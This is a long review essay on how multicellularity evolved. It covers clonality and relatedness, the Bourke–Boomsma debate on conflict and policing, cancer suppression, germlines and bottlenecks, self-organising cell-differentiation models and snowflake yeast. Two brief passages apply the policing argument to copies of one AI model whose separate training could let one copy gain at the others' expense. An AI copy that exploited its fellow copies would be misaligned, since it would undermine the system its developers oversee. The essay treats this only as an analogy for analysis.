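Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested the importance of clonality across 168 species, which represent 17 of the 25 independent origins of multicellularity they counted. In 149 of the species, daughter cells stay with their parent cell and form a clone. In the other 19, separate cells gather, so a group may contain several lineages. They then identified which species are obligately multicellular, meaning that they cannot complete their life cycle as single cells. Mammals are obligately multicellular, but *Dictyostelium* slime moulds are not, because they can live as single cells for many generations and gather only in harsh conditions.

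Nine of the 12 lineages with clonal groups had become obligately multicellular, but none of the five lineages in which cells gather had. Five is a small sample, but if clonality made no difference, all nine obligate lineages would be clonal only about once in 110 tries. The researchers' own test, which allows for the species' shared ancestry, gave a pMCMC of 0.0002. This Bayesian measure can be read much like a p-value, with 0.05 as the usual cut-off. Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had about 100 times as many cells, but cell counts varied so widely that this difference was not statistically significant.

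A species whose cells gather could in principle become obligately multicellular if its cells gathered in every generation. The cells that gather can be close relatives, since average relatedness within natural groups of *Dictyostelium discoideum* is 0.98. Fisher and colleagues suggest that relatedness even slightly below 1 may still hinder this transition. Selection favours keeping the ability to live alone as long as a cell might sometimes do better alone.

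Fisher and colleagues inferred the absence of conflict from the way groups form instead of measuring it, which is an important gap in the study. Growth from a single cell also gives all the cells a shared developmental history, which may make them easier to coordinate. Fisher and colleagues see easier coordination as a mechanism rather than a rival explanation, since selection must still favour specialised cells. But their comparison cannot separate the benefit of easier coordination from the benefit of having no conflict.

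In any case, a group needs more than harmony to become an individual. West and colleagues require mutual dependence as well as negligible conflict, and their examples show that a group can meet one condition without the other:

| Group | Do members need the group to reproduce? | Is conflict negligible? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybees | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* stingless bees | Yes | No |
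| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| *Dictyostelium* slime moulds | No | No |

Social aphids, for example, have little to fight over, but the breeders can still reproduce if the soldiers disappear.

The honeybee is a difficult case for the no-conflict view. West and colleagues judge that repression of competition has played only a limited part in transitions within species, partly because complete repression is hard to evolve. Each further increase tends to bring a smaller benefit, so selection often stops at an intermediate level. But they make an exception for bees, ants and wasps, whose workers are more closely related to their own sons than to their brothers, so some conflict remains even if the queen has mated only once. In their account, monogamy first led to permanent colonies, and multiple mating later led to worker policing, which removed most of the remaining conflict.

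They count this last step as part of the transition, whereas Boomsma counts it as elaboration. Some of the disagreement over policing is therefore about when a transition ends.

### Bourke's reply

Bourke agrees with Boomsma that conflict and its resolution could not have played a part in the origin of multicellularity. The first bodies had few cells, and so few cell divisions in which a harmful mutation could arise.

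His objection is that cells in a clone have identical interests only because each cell is already a harmonious group. By the time complex cells formed bodies, their ancestors had brought transposons and meiotic drive under control, and had limited competition among organelles by inheriting them from one parent. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, conclude that cooperation flourishes in lineages that have already resolved their lower-level conflicts. Suppressing conflict at one level can therefore make policing unnecessary at the next. The argument applies less fully to bacteria, because some cyanobacteria are obligately multicellular but have neither meiosis nor mitochondria to control.

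For insect colonies, Bourke thinks that there was conflict even at the origin, because a family is not a clone. He considers three choices that a young female would have faced in an early colony. The figures below are for termites, in which both sexes have two parents:

| Choice | Relatednesses to compare | In a family | In a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, or leave and breed | Her siblings and her own offspring | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
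| Develop as a worker or as a queen | Her sister's offspring and her own | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Stay sterile, or replace the queen | For the other workers: their siblings and her offspring | 0.5 and 0.25 | 1 and 1 |

Boomsma's argument deals with the choice to help, which involves no conflict. But a larva would rather become a queen than let her sister do so, and the other workers would rather keep their mother than have a sister replace her. Bourke accepts that larvae may have had little influence over whether they became queens if adults controlled their development. A worker had a better chance of replacing the queen, especially in small early colonies, where she had few rivals.

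A worker can replace the queen in this way only if she mates with an outsider, which cannot happen in a closed group. If Boomsma is right that permanent worker castes evolved only in closed groups, this conflict never arose. Bourke suspects instead that colonies closed gradually, as workers lost first the ability to mate and then their ovaries. Bumblebees and some wasps have a distinct worker caste, but their workers still have the organ that stores sperm. That would be surprising if whole generations of workers had become sterile at once.

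He also warns against reading too much into the harmony of living species. Lineages that conflict destroyed left no descendants to compare, so a survey of surviving species will underestimate the damage conflict has done.

### Mutation, cancer and its suppression

The cells of a clone become genetically different over time because they make errors when they copy their DNA. Suppose that one division in a million produces a mutant that multiplies in a way that harms its neighbours. A body of 16 cells takes 15 divisions to build, so only about one such body in 67,000 would contain a mutant. A body of a trillion cells takes about a trillion divisions, and about a million of them would produce a mutant. This mutation rate is illustrative, but at any fixed rate the number of mutations rises with the number of divisions.

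The mutant cell is still almost genetically identical to the others, but its relatedness to them at the altered gene is zero, so selection among cells can favour that gene even if it kills the body. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, call cancers "short-sighted" cheats. A tumour may evolve for a few years but normally dies with its host, whereas the host's defences have evolved over many generations. A few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams are exceptions because they pass between individuals.

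Many of these defences operate inside the mutant cell. Damage to its DNA can trigger programmed cell death, in which the cell destroys itself. Ågren and colleagues call this self-enforcement. Humans have one copy of *TP53*, a gene that suppresses tumours, while elephants have several, and elephant cells destroy themselves at a much higher rate after DNA damage. This may explain why elephants are less likely than humans to die of cancer, despite being much larger. In mammalian blood, many mutations that promote tumours also make a stem cell more likely to mature into a type that no longer divides, so healthy stem cells take its place.

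Other defences come from the surrounding body. Some tissues can push out clumps of cancerous cells, and the immune system detects and destroys tumour cells, which is clearly a form of policing. This immune defence can fail, as it does in Tasmanian devils. The genes that help their immune systems recognise foreign tissue vary little between individuals, so a devil often fails to reject tumour cells from another devil. The resulting facial cancer threatens the species, although the devils now seem to be evolving resistance.

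Organisms may have protections other than policing. Plants and fungi appear to suffer fewer harmful cancers than animals do. Biologists do not know why, but rigid cell walls and immobile cells may keep a tumour from spreading.

Ågren and colleagues regard multicellular organisms as the clearest evidence for enforcement in groups of cells. There is good evidence that large animals need enforcement to stay alive. But Boomsma's claim is about the first small clumps of cells, and this evidence doesn't show that they needed enforcement to form.

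### Bottlenecks and early germlines

Many animals also have two safeguards that are examples of alignment by construction, because they work without detecting anything. One is the single-cell bottleneck, in which each new body grows from one cell. The other is germline segregation, which, early in development, sets aside the only cells whose descendants can become eggs or sperm.

A bottleneck sorts mutants from cooperators. Imagine that a tenth of the cells that could found offspring carry a selfish mutation. If each offspring grows from one cell, a tenth of the offspring will consist entirely of mutants and the rest will have none. The all-mutant bodies have no cooperative cells to exploit, so they do badly. But if each offspring grows from 100 cells drawn at random, nearly all of them will start with between 4% and 16% mutants, and selection among bodies will have little to work on. In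 general, the variance among offspring is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *p* is the share of mutants in the parent and *n* is the number of founding cells. With 100 founding cells, only a hundredth of the variance remains.

Some human disorders show both the selection among cells and the effect of the bottleneck. The stem cells that produce sperm divide throughout a man's life, and certain mutations make them divide faster. Mutant cells therefore become more common with age, and older fathers pass on these mutations more often than the mutation rate alone would predict. Every cell of the child then carries the mutation, which disrupts development.

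Germline segregation limits the time in which a selfish mutant can reach the next generation. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* sets its germline aside after four cell divisions. If experimenters remove those cells, the worm develops normally but produces no eggs or sperm. A later mutation anywhere else in the body dies with the worm. Bourke describes a hypothesis that such germlines evolved because selection favours leaving reproduction to a cell lineage that mutates less than the others. The other lineages will on average be more closely related to that lineage than to one another.

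Yet many animals lack one or both safeguards. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, often reproduces by budding off a complete miniature of itself, and its stem cells can produce both body cells and germ cells throughout its life. For decades, laboratories have kept strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* that reproduce only by splitting in two, and these worms seem to function as well as their sexual relatives. Howe, Rink and colleagues conclude that the potential for conflict is normal in animals but that open conflict, apart from cancer, appears rare. They add that few data exist for the animals in which open conflict would be most likely.

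Their one animal example of cells that cheat in this way is *Botryllus*, a sea squirt whose colonies sometimes fuse. Some strains then stop contributing to the shared body and survive only in the stem cells and reproductive organs. This fits Boomsma's emphasis on closure, since the cheating appears when a second lineage enters the group.

### Do the safeguards explain complex bodies?

If internal conflict limits how complex a body can become, species with stricter safeguards against it should have more cells or more cell types. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin tested this in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (2024), using 138 obligately multicellular species of animals, plants, fungi, algae and bacteria. They started from Fisher and colleagues' data and searched the literature for how each species reproduces.

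They classed a species as having a strict bottleneck only if they found no record of its reproducing by budding, splitting or fragmentation. This may misclassify little-studied species. They classed a germline as early if the animal or alga sets it aside before reproducing and its adult stem cells supply either the germline or the rest of the body, but never both. Their statistical models accounted for shared ancestry and, in the comparisons of cell types below, for the number of cells.

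| Comparison | pMCMC |
|---|---|
| Early germline and number of cell types, all species | 0.012 |
| Early germline and number of cell types, animals only | 0.018 |
| Early germline and number of cell types, without animals | 0.669 |
| Early germline and number of cells | 0.933 |
| Strict bottleneck and number of cell types | 0.573 |
| Strict bottleneck and number of cells | 0.197 |

Species with an early germline had more cell types for their size. Converted from the model's logarithmic scale, the estimate is that species with a late germline had between 10% and 57% fewer cell types. The association disappears when animals are excluded, and it weakens, to a pMCMC between 0.075 and 0.127, when the model does not adjust for the number of cells.

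A strict bottleneck had no detectable association with complexity, although species that had one were also more likely to have an early germline. All the species in the sample belong to lineages that form groups by cell division, so the comparison is between bottlenecks in every generation and less regular ones, and it doesn't show that bottlenecks are useless. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin suggest that an occasional bottleneck may be enough to keep selfish lineages from persisting.

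They also doubt that reduced conflict explains the result for germlines. Early germlines occur in only five groups in their data, four of animals and one of algae, and the algae did not become correspondingly complex, so some other trait peculiar to animals could be responsible. Setting the germline aside early might also help in a way unrelated to conflict, because the remaining cells no longer have to stay capable of becoming anything. Animals that bud or split are often built from repeated units, each of which needs versatile stem cells, and they can grow large by adding units without adding new types of cell. The study is therefore weak evidence that suppressing conflict made complex bodies possible.

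### How modular design contains the damage

Conflict may do less harm in a body that is modular in another sense, where each mutation affects only one trait. Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, studied this with a model that treats an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. In the original version, by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, the space has a single best point, and a mutation can spread if it moves the organism closer to that point. Rautiala and Gardner gave the space two best points, one for each of two parties that influence the organism, such as the genes inherited from its mother and those inherited from its father. Each mutation serves one party and is favoured if it moves the organism closer to that party's best point.

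Although the parties disagree about only one trait, the organism never settles. A mutation can overshoot its target, so the disputed trait often ends up beyond both parties' optima. If mutations alter many traits at once, they also keep disturbing traits on which the parties agree. The average error in each trait stays about the same however many traits there are, so the total error grows roughly with the square root of their number. For example, an organism with 16 traits is about twice as far from its optimum as one with four. With two or more traits, each party would do better in the long run by conceding to the other, but conceding tends to make it worse off in the short term.

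Bourke uses this result to argue against Boomsma's claim that conflict over the allocation of resources does not harm their acquisition. If the same mutations affect both, conflict over allocation will also harm acquisition.

When each mutation in the model alters only one trait, the damage stops spreading. The undisputed traits reach their optimum, and only the disputed trait keeps fluctuating. Rautiala and Gardner propose that this modularity was a crucial and overlooked aid to major transitions. Their evidence is purely theoretical, and the model covers only two parties and either full modularity or none. Modularity also does not resolve the conflict itself, which still needs policing or some way of aligning the parties' interests.

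### When policing should begin to matter

If the no-conflict view is right, small and young clonal groups should need little policing, and the need should increase as a group grows, lasts longer and accumulates variation. Frank's model similarly predicts little policing among clones, because they are too closely related for it to bring a net benefit. Insect colonies also fit the view, since permanent worker castes evolved before queens took many mates, and before the worker policing that followed in honeybees. So do elephants, which have large bodies and extra copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. Plants are a partial exception, since many grow large and live long with few harmful cancers, perhaps because their structure limits cancers as policing does in animals.

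The prediction applies only to groups whose members start with the same interests, so it does not cover copies of one AI model that developers score on separate local metrics. If the copies share a reward, the case for policing should strengthen once developers train, keep or discard them separately.

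## The view that specialised parts arise without elaborate control

A cell in a clone gains nothing by cheating, but clonal descent does not explain how cells come to differ. An animal's cells carry the same genes, yet some become muscle and others nerve. Developmental biologists usually explain this by chemical gradients. A chemical is more concentrated at one end of the embryo, and each cell switches genes on or off according to the concentration around it. Furusawa and Kaneko, in *Morphogenesis, plasticity and irreversibility*, object that this leaves the gradient unexplained, because cells at the two ends must already behave differently to produce one. In some species, such as fruit flies, the mother lays down a gradient in the egg, but she does not set every axis of the body this way.

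Furusawa and Kaneko's 2000 model has no initial gradient inside the embryo, no genetic programme and no assigned roles. They also asked why bodies have different types of cell at all, since a simple set of reactions would be enough to copy identical cells quickly.

### How the model works

Each simulated cell contains 20 chemicals. Each chemical turns into others through six reactions, and each reaction needs a catalyst, a chemical that drives the reaction without being changed itself. The computer picks the products and catalysts at random before a run starts. Every cell in the run has the same list of reactions, called its network.

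Three of the 20 chemicals can cross the cell's membrane. They serve as food and are the only way cells affect one another. A cell changes the concentrations in the medium its neighbours also feed from, but it cannot signal to them.

Let *x* be the concentration of one chemical inside a cell. It changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = Σ *sk*² − Σ *xk*² + *σD*(*X* − *x*) − *μx*

The first sum covers the reactions that make the chemical, where *s* and *k* are the concentrations of the starting material and the catalyst. The second covers the reactions that use it up. The third term is the flow through the membrane, where *X* is the concentration just outside the cell, *D* sets the speed of diffusion, and *σ* is 1 for the three chemicals that can cross and 0 for the rest. The last term is dilution, since a growing cell spreads its contents over a larger volume. The growth rate, *μ*, is the total net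 flow through the membrane, so a cell grows only as fast as it takes in food.

Doubling the catalyst's concentration makes a reaction four times as fast, because the rate depends on the square of that concentration. Chemicals that help make one another can therefore increase rapidly until they run short of material, and in some networks their concentrations never become steady.

A run starts with one cell of random composition. A cell divides when its volume has doubled, and the two new cells share its contents equally except for random differences of about one part in a million. The cells form a line in a strip of medium, and food enters only from the two ends. Furusawa and Kaneko chose a line because it is easy to compute, and they report that preliminary simulations in two dimensions agreed with the results from the line.

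### Why uniform colonies stall

Furusawa and Kaneko ran the model with 800 random networks. In about 5% of them, or some 40, the number of cells grew exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. In the rest it grew linearly, by about the same number of cells in each period, so each doubling took about twice as long as the one before.

In the slow colonies, all the cells had the same composition and so needed the same food. The cells at the two ends of the line took it first and those in between stopped growing, so the colony grew only at its two ends, however long it became.

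In the fast colonies, the cells' chemistry was chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between cells kept growing. Most of these colonies developed several distinct cell types, up to six, which used the nutrients differently. Chemicals flowed between neighbouring cells when their compositions differed or their concentrations rose and fell at different times, and this flow carried food to the interior. A few chaotic colonies grew exponentially without forming distinct types, at least up to 200 cells, but colonies with distinct types grew faster.

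Some cells in a fast colony do not multiply. In the example that Furusawa and Kaneko describe in most detail, one of the four types does all the dividing, two keep a constant volume and the fourth slowly shrinks. This resembles a body in which most cells stop reproducing, although nothing in the model evolved to cause this.

The explanation for stalling depends on food moving only by diffusion. Narayanasamy, Bingham and colleagues (2025), in *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast*, studied clusters of yeast that had evolved under daily selection for large size. Each cluster contains hundreds of thousands of related cells and has no specialised means of moving food. Diffusion alone should support a cluster only about 0.05 millimetres across, yet clusters more than a millimetre wide still grew exponentially in liquid. As the cells turn sugar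 into alcohol, the liquid around them becomes lighter and rises, which draws in fresh liquid from the sides. On solid jelly, where no such current can form, growth was linear, as in the model. Specialisation is therefore one way for a large colony to feed its interior, but not the only way.

### How identical cells become different

Kaneko and his colleague Tetsuya Yomo call the process behind the cell types isologous diversification: identical units become different because their internal dynamics are unstable and they interact. Kaneko, in *From Coupled Dynamical Systems to Biological Irreversibility*, traces the idea to a simpler system that contains no cells at all. It consists of *N* identical elements, each with a value *x* that changes at every step according to

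*x*ᵢ(next) = (1 − *ε*) *f*(*x*ᵢ) + (*ε*/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ), with *f*(*x*) = 1 − *ax*²

The function *f* can be chaotic, which drives the elements apart. The sum is an average over all the elements, and it pulls them together with strength *ε*. All the elements move in step if this pull dominates, and each moves differently if the chaos does. In between, they split into groups that move in step internally but differ from one another, even though every element follows the same rule.

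In the cell models, this happens in stages. At first all the cells oscillate together and divide at the same time, going from one to two, four and eight. The small differences from each division then begin to grow. A difference of one part in a million needs only about 20 doublings to become as large as the concentrations themselves. The cells fall out of step and take up food in turn, which *Diversity, Stability, Recursivity, and Rule Generation in Biological System* describes as a form of time-sharing. As the number of cells increases, their interactions become stronger, and some cells shift to a different average composition. Their daughters inherit that composition, and the model then has distinct cell types.

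The types last because they support one another. Cells compete less for food when they are in different states, and some types cannot exist without the others. In *Theory of Robustness of Irreversible Differentiation in a Stem Cell System*, Furusawa and Kaneko closely examined a version of the model with 32 chemicals. New types first appeared when the colony reached 64 cells. One of them was stable only among other cells, and a cell of this type reverted to the original type when the researchers placed it alone in a medium.

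The original cells resemble stem cells, which can either copy themselves or produce other types. They contain many different chemicals, whose levels fluctuate chaotically. The types that arise from them contain fewer chemicals, and their chemistry is steady or oscillates regularly. In most cases these cells can produce only their own kind. Furusawa and Kaneko measured how chaotic each type was with the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which is higher for more chaotic systems. In the four-type colony from the 2000 model, it was 0.00024 for the stem-like cells and less than a fifth of that for each of the other types. They suggest that real cells also lose the ability to produce other types because their chemistry becomes less varied and less chaotic. When they proposed this, nobody had observed such chaotic chemistry in a stem cell, and Kaneko accepts that results from a class of models alone cannot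 establish the theory.

### Repair and reproduction

Although the colony depends on chaos, its mix of cell types proved stable. In the 32-chemical version, Furusawa and Kaneko held the number of cells at 200 and started from different mixtures of the four types. Each time, the colony settled at about 60 stem-like cells and 50, 50 and 40 of the other types. When they removed most cells of one type, stem-like cells turned into that type more often until the mix had roughly recovered. This happens without any cell counting the others, because the mix of types changes the medium, which slightly alters the chemistry of the stem-like cells and so the chance that they will change type. The types also survived moderate random noise in the reactions. From the amount of noise the types tolerated, Furusawa and Kaneko estimate that a real cell would need at least 100 to 1,000 molecules for the process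 to be reliable.

In an earlier version, described in *Emergence of Multicellular Organisms with Dynamic Differentiation and Spatial Pattern* (1998), Furusawa and Kaneko placed the cells on a surface. The cell types formed rings, with stem-like cells on the outside. When Furusawa and Kaneko cut away a quarter of a cluster, the cells at the wound received more food, divided faster and gradually restored the pattern.

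These clusters could also reproduce. As a cluster grew, its inner core expanded to the edge and broke single cells or small groups off the outer layer. These drifted into fresh medium and grew into new clusters. The old core stopped dividing and its chemistry stopped changing, which Furusawa and Kaneko compare to the death of an organism.

The researchers had to intervene more to produce this life cycle than to produce the cell types. When all the cells stuck to one another, the cluster grew to a certain size and stopped without producing any offspring. It reproduced only after the researchers added a rule that two particular types do not stick together. All the results on a surface also come from a single reaction network. The model shows that a life cycle can follow from simple rules of growth and adhesion, but not how a colony would come to have a suitable adhesion rule.

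### Is complexity a necessary result of evolution?

Furusawa and Kaneko argue that once cells form a multicellular unit, complex bodies with different cell types are "a necessary course in evolution". This is a much stronger claim than that specialisation can arise by itself. The abstract of a companion paper, *Complex Organization in Multicellularity as a Necessity in Evolution*, repeats it. Similar ideas are still current. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) lists chemical networks that oscillate in cell colonies among the reasons to think multicellularity is more likely than it once seemed.

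They support the conclusion with a simulated evolution experiment. They let the reaction networks mutate, kept the colonies that grew fastest and found that networks of the fast, chaotic kind emerged and survived. They also cite *Volvox*, a green alga that forms hollow balls of cells. A mutant with only one cell type grows more slowly than the normal form.

The experiment shows that selection for fast-growing colonies can find these networks, even though they are rare. It does not show that the outcome is necessary, because the researchers chose fast growth as the criterion, and in nature a colony might instead succeed by resisting predators or surviving drought. The yeast clusters also show that a uniform colony can keep growing exponentially if its food does not have to arrive by diffusion.

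How often specialisation appears also depends on the version of the model. In the version on a surface, about 40% of networks oscillated and about a fifth of those produced different cell types, or 8% of all networks. In the 32-chemical version, only about 10% oscillated and about a fifth of those produced different types, or 2% of all networks. With 20 chemicals, specialisation usually requires between about three and nine reactions per chemical. Outside that range, the concentrations usually settle to constant values and the cells stay alike. The results within that range hold for different rates of reaction and diffusion, provided the two rates are similar, and whether or not the catalyst's concentration is squared.

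"Without any elaborate control mechanism" therefore means only that nothing in the model assigns roles to cells or gives them information about their position. Most random networks do not produce specialised cells, so something still has to select a suitable network. Evolution can do this by favouring some colonies over others, and in the simulations the researchers did it.

Solé and Duran-Nebreda (2014), in *In silico transitions to multicellularity*, discuss these models under the heading "Multicellularity for free". They interpret the models as showing that cells can become multicellular and divide up tasks as a side effect of their interactions, without any selection. They treat whether this makes the cells fitter as a separate question. Furusawa and Kaneko (1998) likewise called the question of selective advantage unimportant for their scenario. The claim that multicellularity can arise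 this way is much better supported than the stronger claim of necessity.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

The 2000 model seems to bear on conflict because Furusawa and Kaneko contrast "cooperative" colonies with "selfish" cells. Their selfish cells, which often divide fast alone but slowly in a crowd of their own kind, have simple networks in which a few reactions do most of the work. The cheats in the policing debate also do badly among their own kind, which makes the two easy to confuse, but they differ in other ways:

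| | "Selfish" cells in the model | Cheats in the policing debate |
|---|---|---|
| How they gain | They divide fast when alone | They use what cooperators provide |
| Whom they harm | Cells with the same network | Cooperators in the same group |
| The relevant comparison | One uniform colony with another colony | Two variants within one colony |

Every cell in a colony in the model has the same network, so mutants never compete with other cells inside a colony. The evolution experiment also selects whole colonies. A given network's share of a colony is therefore always 0 or 1, and the within-group term in the formula for the two levels of selection is zero. The fast colonies did not overcome selfish competition among their members, because the experiment's design excluded it.

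In the model, cells stop dividing because of their chemistry and surroundings, and no cell can inherit a different response, as a cancer cell can. The tests of repair also leave out such inherited changes. A colony that replaces missing cells can cope with losses, but a mutant that kept dividing whatever the mix of cell types might take advantage of the process that restores the balance.

### When specialised cells exploit one another

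A later model from Kaneko's group shows that specialisation does not guarantee cooperation, even among cells with identical networks. *Symbiotic Cell Differentiation and Cooperative Growth in Multicellular Aggregates* (Yamagishi, Saito and Kaneko, 2015) describes the 2000 result as only "indirect cooperation". Using different nutrients reduced competition between the cells, but they did not help one another grow faster than a cell on its own. To test for this stronger kind of cooperation, Yamagishi and colleagues supplied a single nutrient and compared 100 interacting cells with an isolated one, using hundreds of random networks.

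In some networks, the cells split into types that exchanged useful chemicals, and they all grew faster. A specialised cell makes fewer chemicals, so each is more concentrated and reactions speed up. Yamagishi and colleagues estimate the gain roughly as

(*q*′/*q*) × [(*k* − 1)/(*k*′ − 1)]^*α*

where *k* is the number of chemicals in an isolated cell, *q* is the number of its reactions that use the nutrient, and the primes mark the same figures for a specialised cell. The exponent *α* is the power to which the catalyst's concentration is raised. In one network, specialisation reduces the chemicals from six to four and the reactions from four to two. With *α* at 2, the estimate is ½ × (5/3)², or about 1.4, so specialised cells grow about 40% faster. With *α* at 1 it is 0.83, and specialising would slow them down.

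In other networks, the cells specialised but grew more slowly than an isolated cell. One type received chemicals from another and gave nothing useful back, which Yamagishi and colleagues describe as exploitation. This arose without mutation, but both types carry the same network, so exploitation slows the colony's growth without helping one network replace another within it. Selection among colonies could remove such a network without any policing inside them.

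Even mutual help could be unstable. In one network, the more common type kept a growing share of its products and outgrew the rarer type, which eventually died out. The survivors could not stay specialised without their partners, so they reverted to the unspecialised state, split into two types again and repeated the cycle. When the researchers let one more chemical cross the membrane, the two types stayed in balance.

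This is the closest these models come to within-group selection, since daughters inherit their mother's type and one type displaces the other. The colony recovers because every survivor still has the complete network and can produce the lost type again. If a mutant that had lost the reactions for the other role took over, the colony would lose that role permanently.

The models are therefore good evidence that identical members can take on different roles, and keep them in proportion, without anything assigning those roles. But they don't show what would happen in a composite AI system built from copies of one model if training changed one copy so that it gained at the others' expense. The equivalent test in cells would place a fast-dividing "selfish" cell inside a specialised colony and see whether its descendants take over. None of these simulations runs that test, because all the cells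 in a colony share one network.

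## Whether self-organised groups survive competition among their members

A colony in Furusawa and Kaneko's model cannot contain cheats, because all its cells share one reaction network, but mutation keeps producing cheats in real groups. Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2020) modelled this situation in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, asking how group size and mutation rate determine whether cheats or cooperators become more common in groups without policing.

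### Group size and mutation rate

The simulated population consists of 500,000 replicators, which could stand for molecules in a simple cell or cells in a body. Each has a heritable degree of altruism. A more altruistic replicator leaves fewer copies than its neighbours, but its group leaves more. Each new copy has a probability *m* of mutating to a slightly higher or lower degree of altruism. A group that grows beyond *N* members splits at random into two, and no replicator moves between groups.

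When selection is weak, average altruism changes in each generation by about

*SV* − *sv*

The capitals refer to groups and the small letters to members within a group. *V* is the variance among the groups' averages, *v* is the variance inside groups, and *S* and *s* are the strengths of selection at the two levels. Altruism therefore increases if

*V*/(*V* + *v*) > *s*/(*S* + *s*)

The left-hand side is relatedness. If selection is equally strong at both levels, relatedness has to be above a half.

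Group size matters because mutation adds variation to every group, while chance removes it, and chance works faster in small groups. The variance inside groups therefore grows in proportion to both *N* and *m*. The variance among groups hardly depends on *N* and, unless selection is extremely weak, rises less steeply with *m*. Larger groups and more frequent mutation thus favour cheats. The two levels of selection balance when

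*N* ∝ *m*^−*α*

Here *N* is the largest group size at which altruism can hold its own. The exponent *α* determines how far that size falls when mutation becomes more common:

| Model | *α* | Largest group size after a tenfold rise in mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Graded altruism, extremely weak selection | 0 | Unchanged |
| Graded altruism, weak selection | About 1/3 | 46% of the original |
| Earlier models of simple cells | About 1/2 | 32% of the original |
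| All-or-nothing altruism, extremely weak selection | About 1 | 10% of the original |

Mutation does the most damage when altruism is all or nothing. Each mutation then turns an altruist into a cheat or a cheat into an altruist, which pulls every group towards an even mixture. The groups become more alike, and selection among them has less to work on. For this case the geneticist Motoo Kimura had already found the balance, which in terms of the average group size, *n*, is

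*n* = *S*/(4*sm*)

If selection is equally strong between groups and within them, and one copy in a hundred mutates, cooperators are in the majority only when groups average fewer than 25 members. If one copy in a million mutates, the limit is 250,000. An animal with a trillion cells far exceeds that, but most animals reproduce through a single-cell bottleneck instead of splitting at random.

When selection is strong, the simulated groups never reach a steady state. A group grows and divides while cheats accumulate in it, and then it shrinks. Very rarely, the last few members of a shrinking group happen to be altruists, and the group recovers. Takeuchi and colleagues traced the ancestry of the surviving groups and found repeated recoveries of this kind. A population of groups can therefore last indefinitely without policing, even though cheats ruin most of its groups.

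The model assumes that the strengths of selection stay constant, so it describes only short-term evolution. Takeuchi and colleagues left an experimental test of the scaling law to future work.

### Cells that stay together for their own benefit

A group can also hold together because its members gain nothing by leaving. *Evolution of multicellularity by collective integration of spatial information* (Colizzi, Vroomans and Merks, 2020) simulated 200 cells that had to find food by following a faint, noisy chemical trail. A cell's chance of reproducing depended only on how close it was to the food at the end of each season. The simulation did not reward cells for belonging to a group, but it let their stickiness evolve.

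In these simulations, lone cells followed the trail to food badly. Cells that stuck together pushed one another into streams, and the cluster moved almost straight towards the food, although its members moved no faster than lone cells. When seasons were long enough, stickiness evolved and the population became multicellular. When the food moved too often, cells evolved to scatter instead, so that some were always near the next source. A simulated cell gives up nothing by sticking to others, so it has no opportunity to cheat.

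In a later version of the model, cells could cheat. Vroomans and Colizzi (2023), in *Evolution of selfish multicellularity*, let each cell migrate or divide, but not both at once, and let it divide at most three times per season. A cell that divides early in the season can contribute little to migration, because its neighbours carry it along. A cell that migrates first helps to carry the group but may run out of time to divide.

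Vroomans and Colizzi started 20 new populations from cells that had evolved alone and migrated before dividing, and allowed stickiness to evolve. All 20 populations became multicellular, and in all of them cells evolved to divide earlier. Mutants that let others carry them consistently displaced mutants that did more of the carrying. The clusters still stayed together, an outcome Vroomans and Colizzi call "selfish multicellularity".

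The clusters survived because each cell could divide only three times, which limited cheating. After that, migrating was its best option. Cells that divided early even had an advantage near the food, where they pushed forward while late dividers stood still to divide. When the researchers raised the limit to seven divisions or more, the cells filled the whole space, no longer needed to travel, and evolved to do nothing but divide.

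All the cells in a run ended up in one large cluster, so selection among groups could not favour the more cooperative cells. Vroomans and Colizzi suggest that competition between clusters might reverse the trend towards selfishness and may be necessary for stable specialisation. Their result shows that a group can stay in one piece while cooperation inside it declines, though people debating policing often treat cohesion and cooperation as the same thing.

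### Yeast clusters that renew their own clonality

Snowflake yeast shows how the shape of a group can keep cheats from accumulating. In *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015) studied clusters that had evolved from single-celled baker's yeast. Each day the experimenters had kept only the cells that sank fastest, and within 60 days all ten populations had become multicellular. Disabling a single gene, *ACE2*, is enough to make daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, so the cluster grows into a branching shape like a snowflake.

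As a cluster grows, its cells press against one another until a connection breaks and a branch comes off. Every cell in that branch descends from the cell at its base. The new cluster has therefore passed through a single-cell bottleneck, even if it contains dozens of cells when it breaks away.

Suppose that half of a 16-celled cluster descends from one mutant cell. Wherever the cluster breaks, the branch that comes off is all mutant or all normal. If a loose clump of the same cells released random groups of up to eight, only 0.6% of the possible groups would be all mutant. Ratcliff and colleagues stress that this sorting follows from the cluster's geometry and requires no adaptation against cheating.

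Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, tested how much the sorting matters. From the same single-celled ancestor they engineered snowflake yeast and "floc" yeast, whose separate cells stick to whichever cells they meet. They kept 20 populations of each for 24 weeks, or about 700 generations. Every day the yeast grew for 24 hours and then had five minutes to sink, after which only the cells at the bottom of the tube went on to the next day. The researchers then made the evolved yeast compete with its ancestor:

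| | Snowflake yeast | Floc yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Change in sinking speed when grown alone | 1.3 times as fast | 12 times as fast |
| Advantage over the ancestor during growth | About 6% | 24–30% |
| Advantage over the ancestor during sinking | 28% | Not significant |
| Assortment (0 = random groups, 1 = clones) | 1 | 0.06 |

Floc yeast became much better at sinking but gained almost no competitive advantage from it, because ancestral cells stuck to the improved cells and sank with them. Selection therefore acted mainly on how fast individual cells divided. The flocs persisted because the daily sinking step kept favouring cells that clumped, but they did not adapt as groups as the snowflake clusters did.

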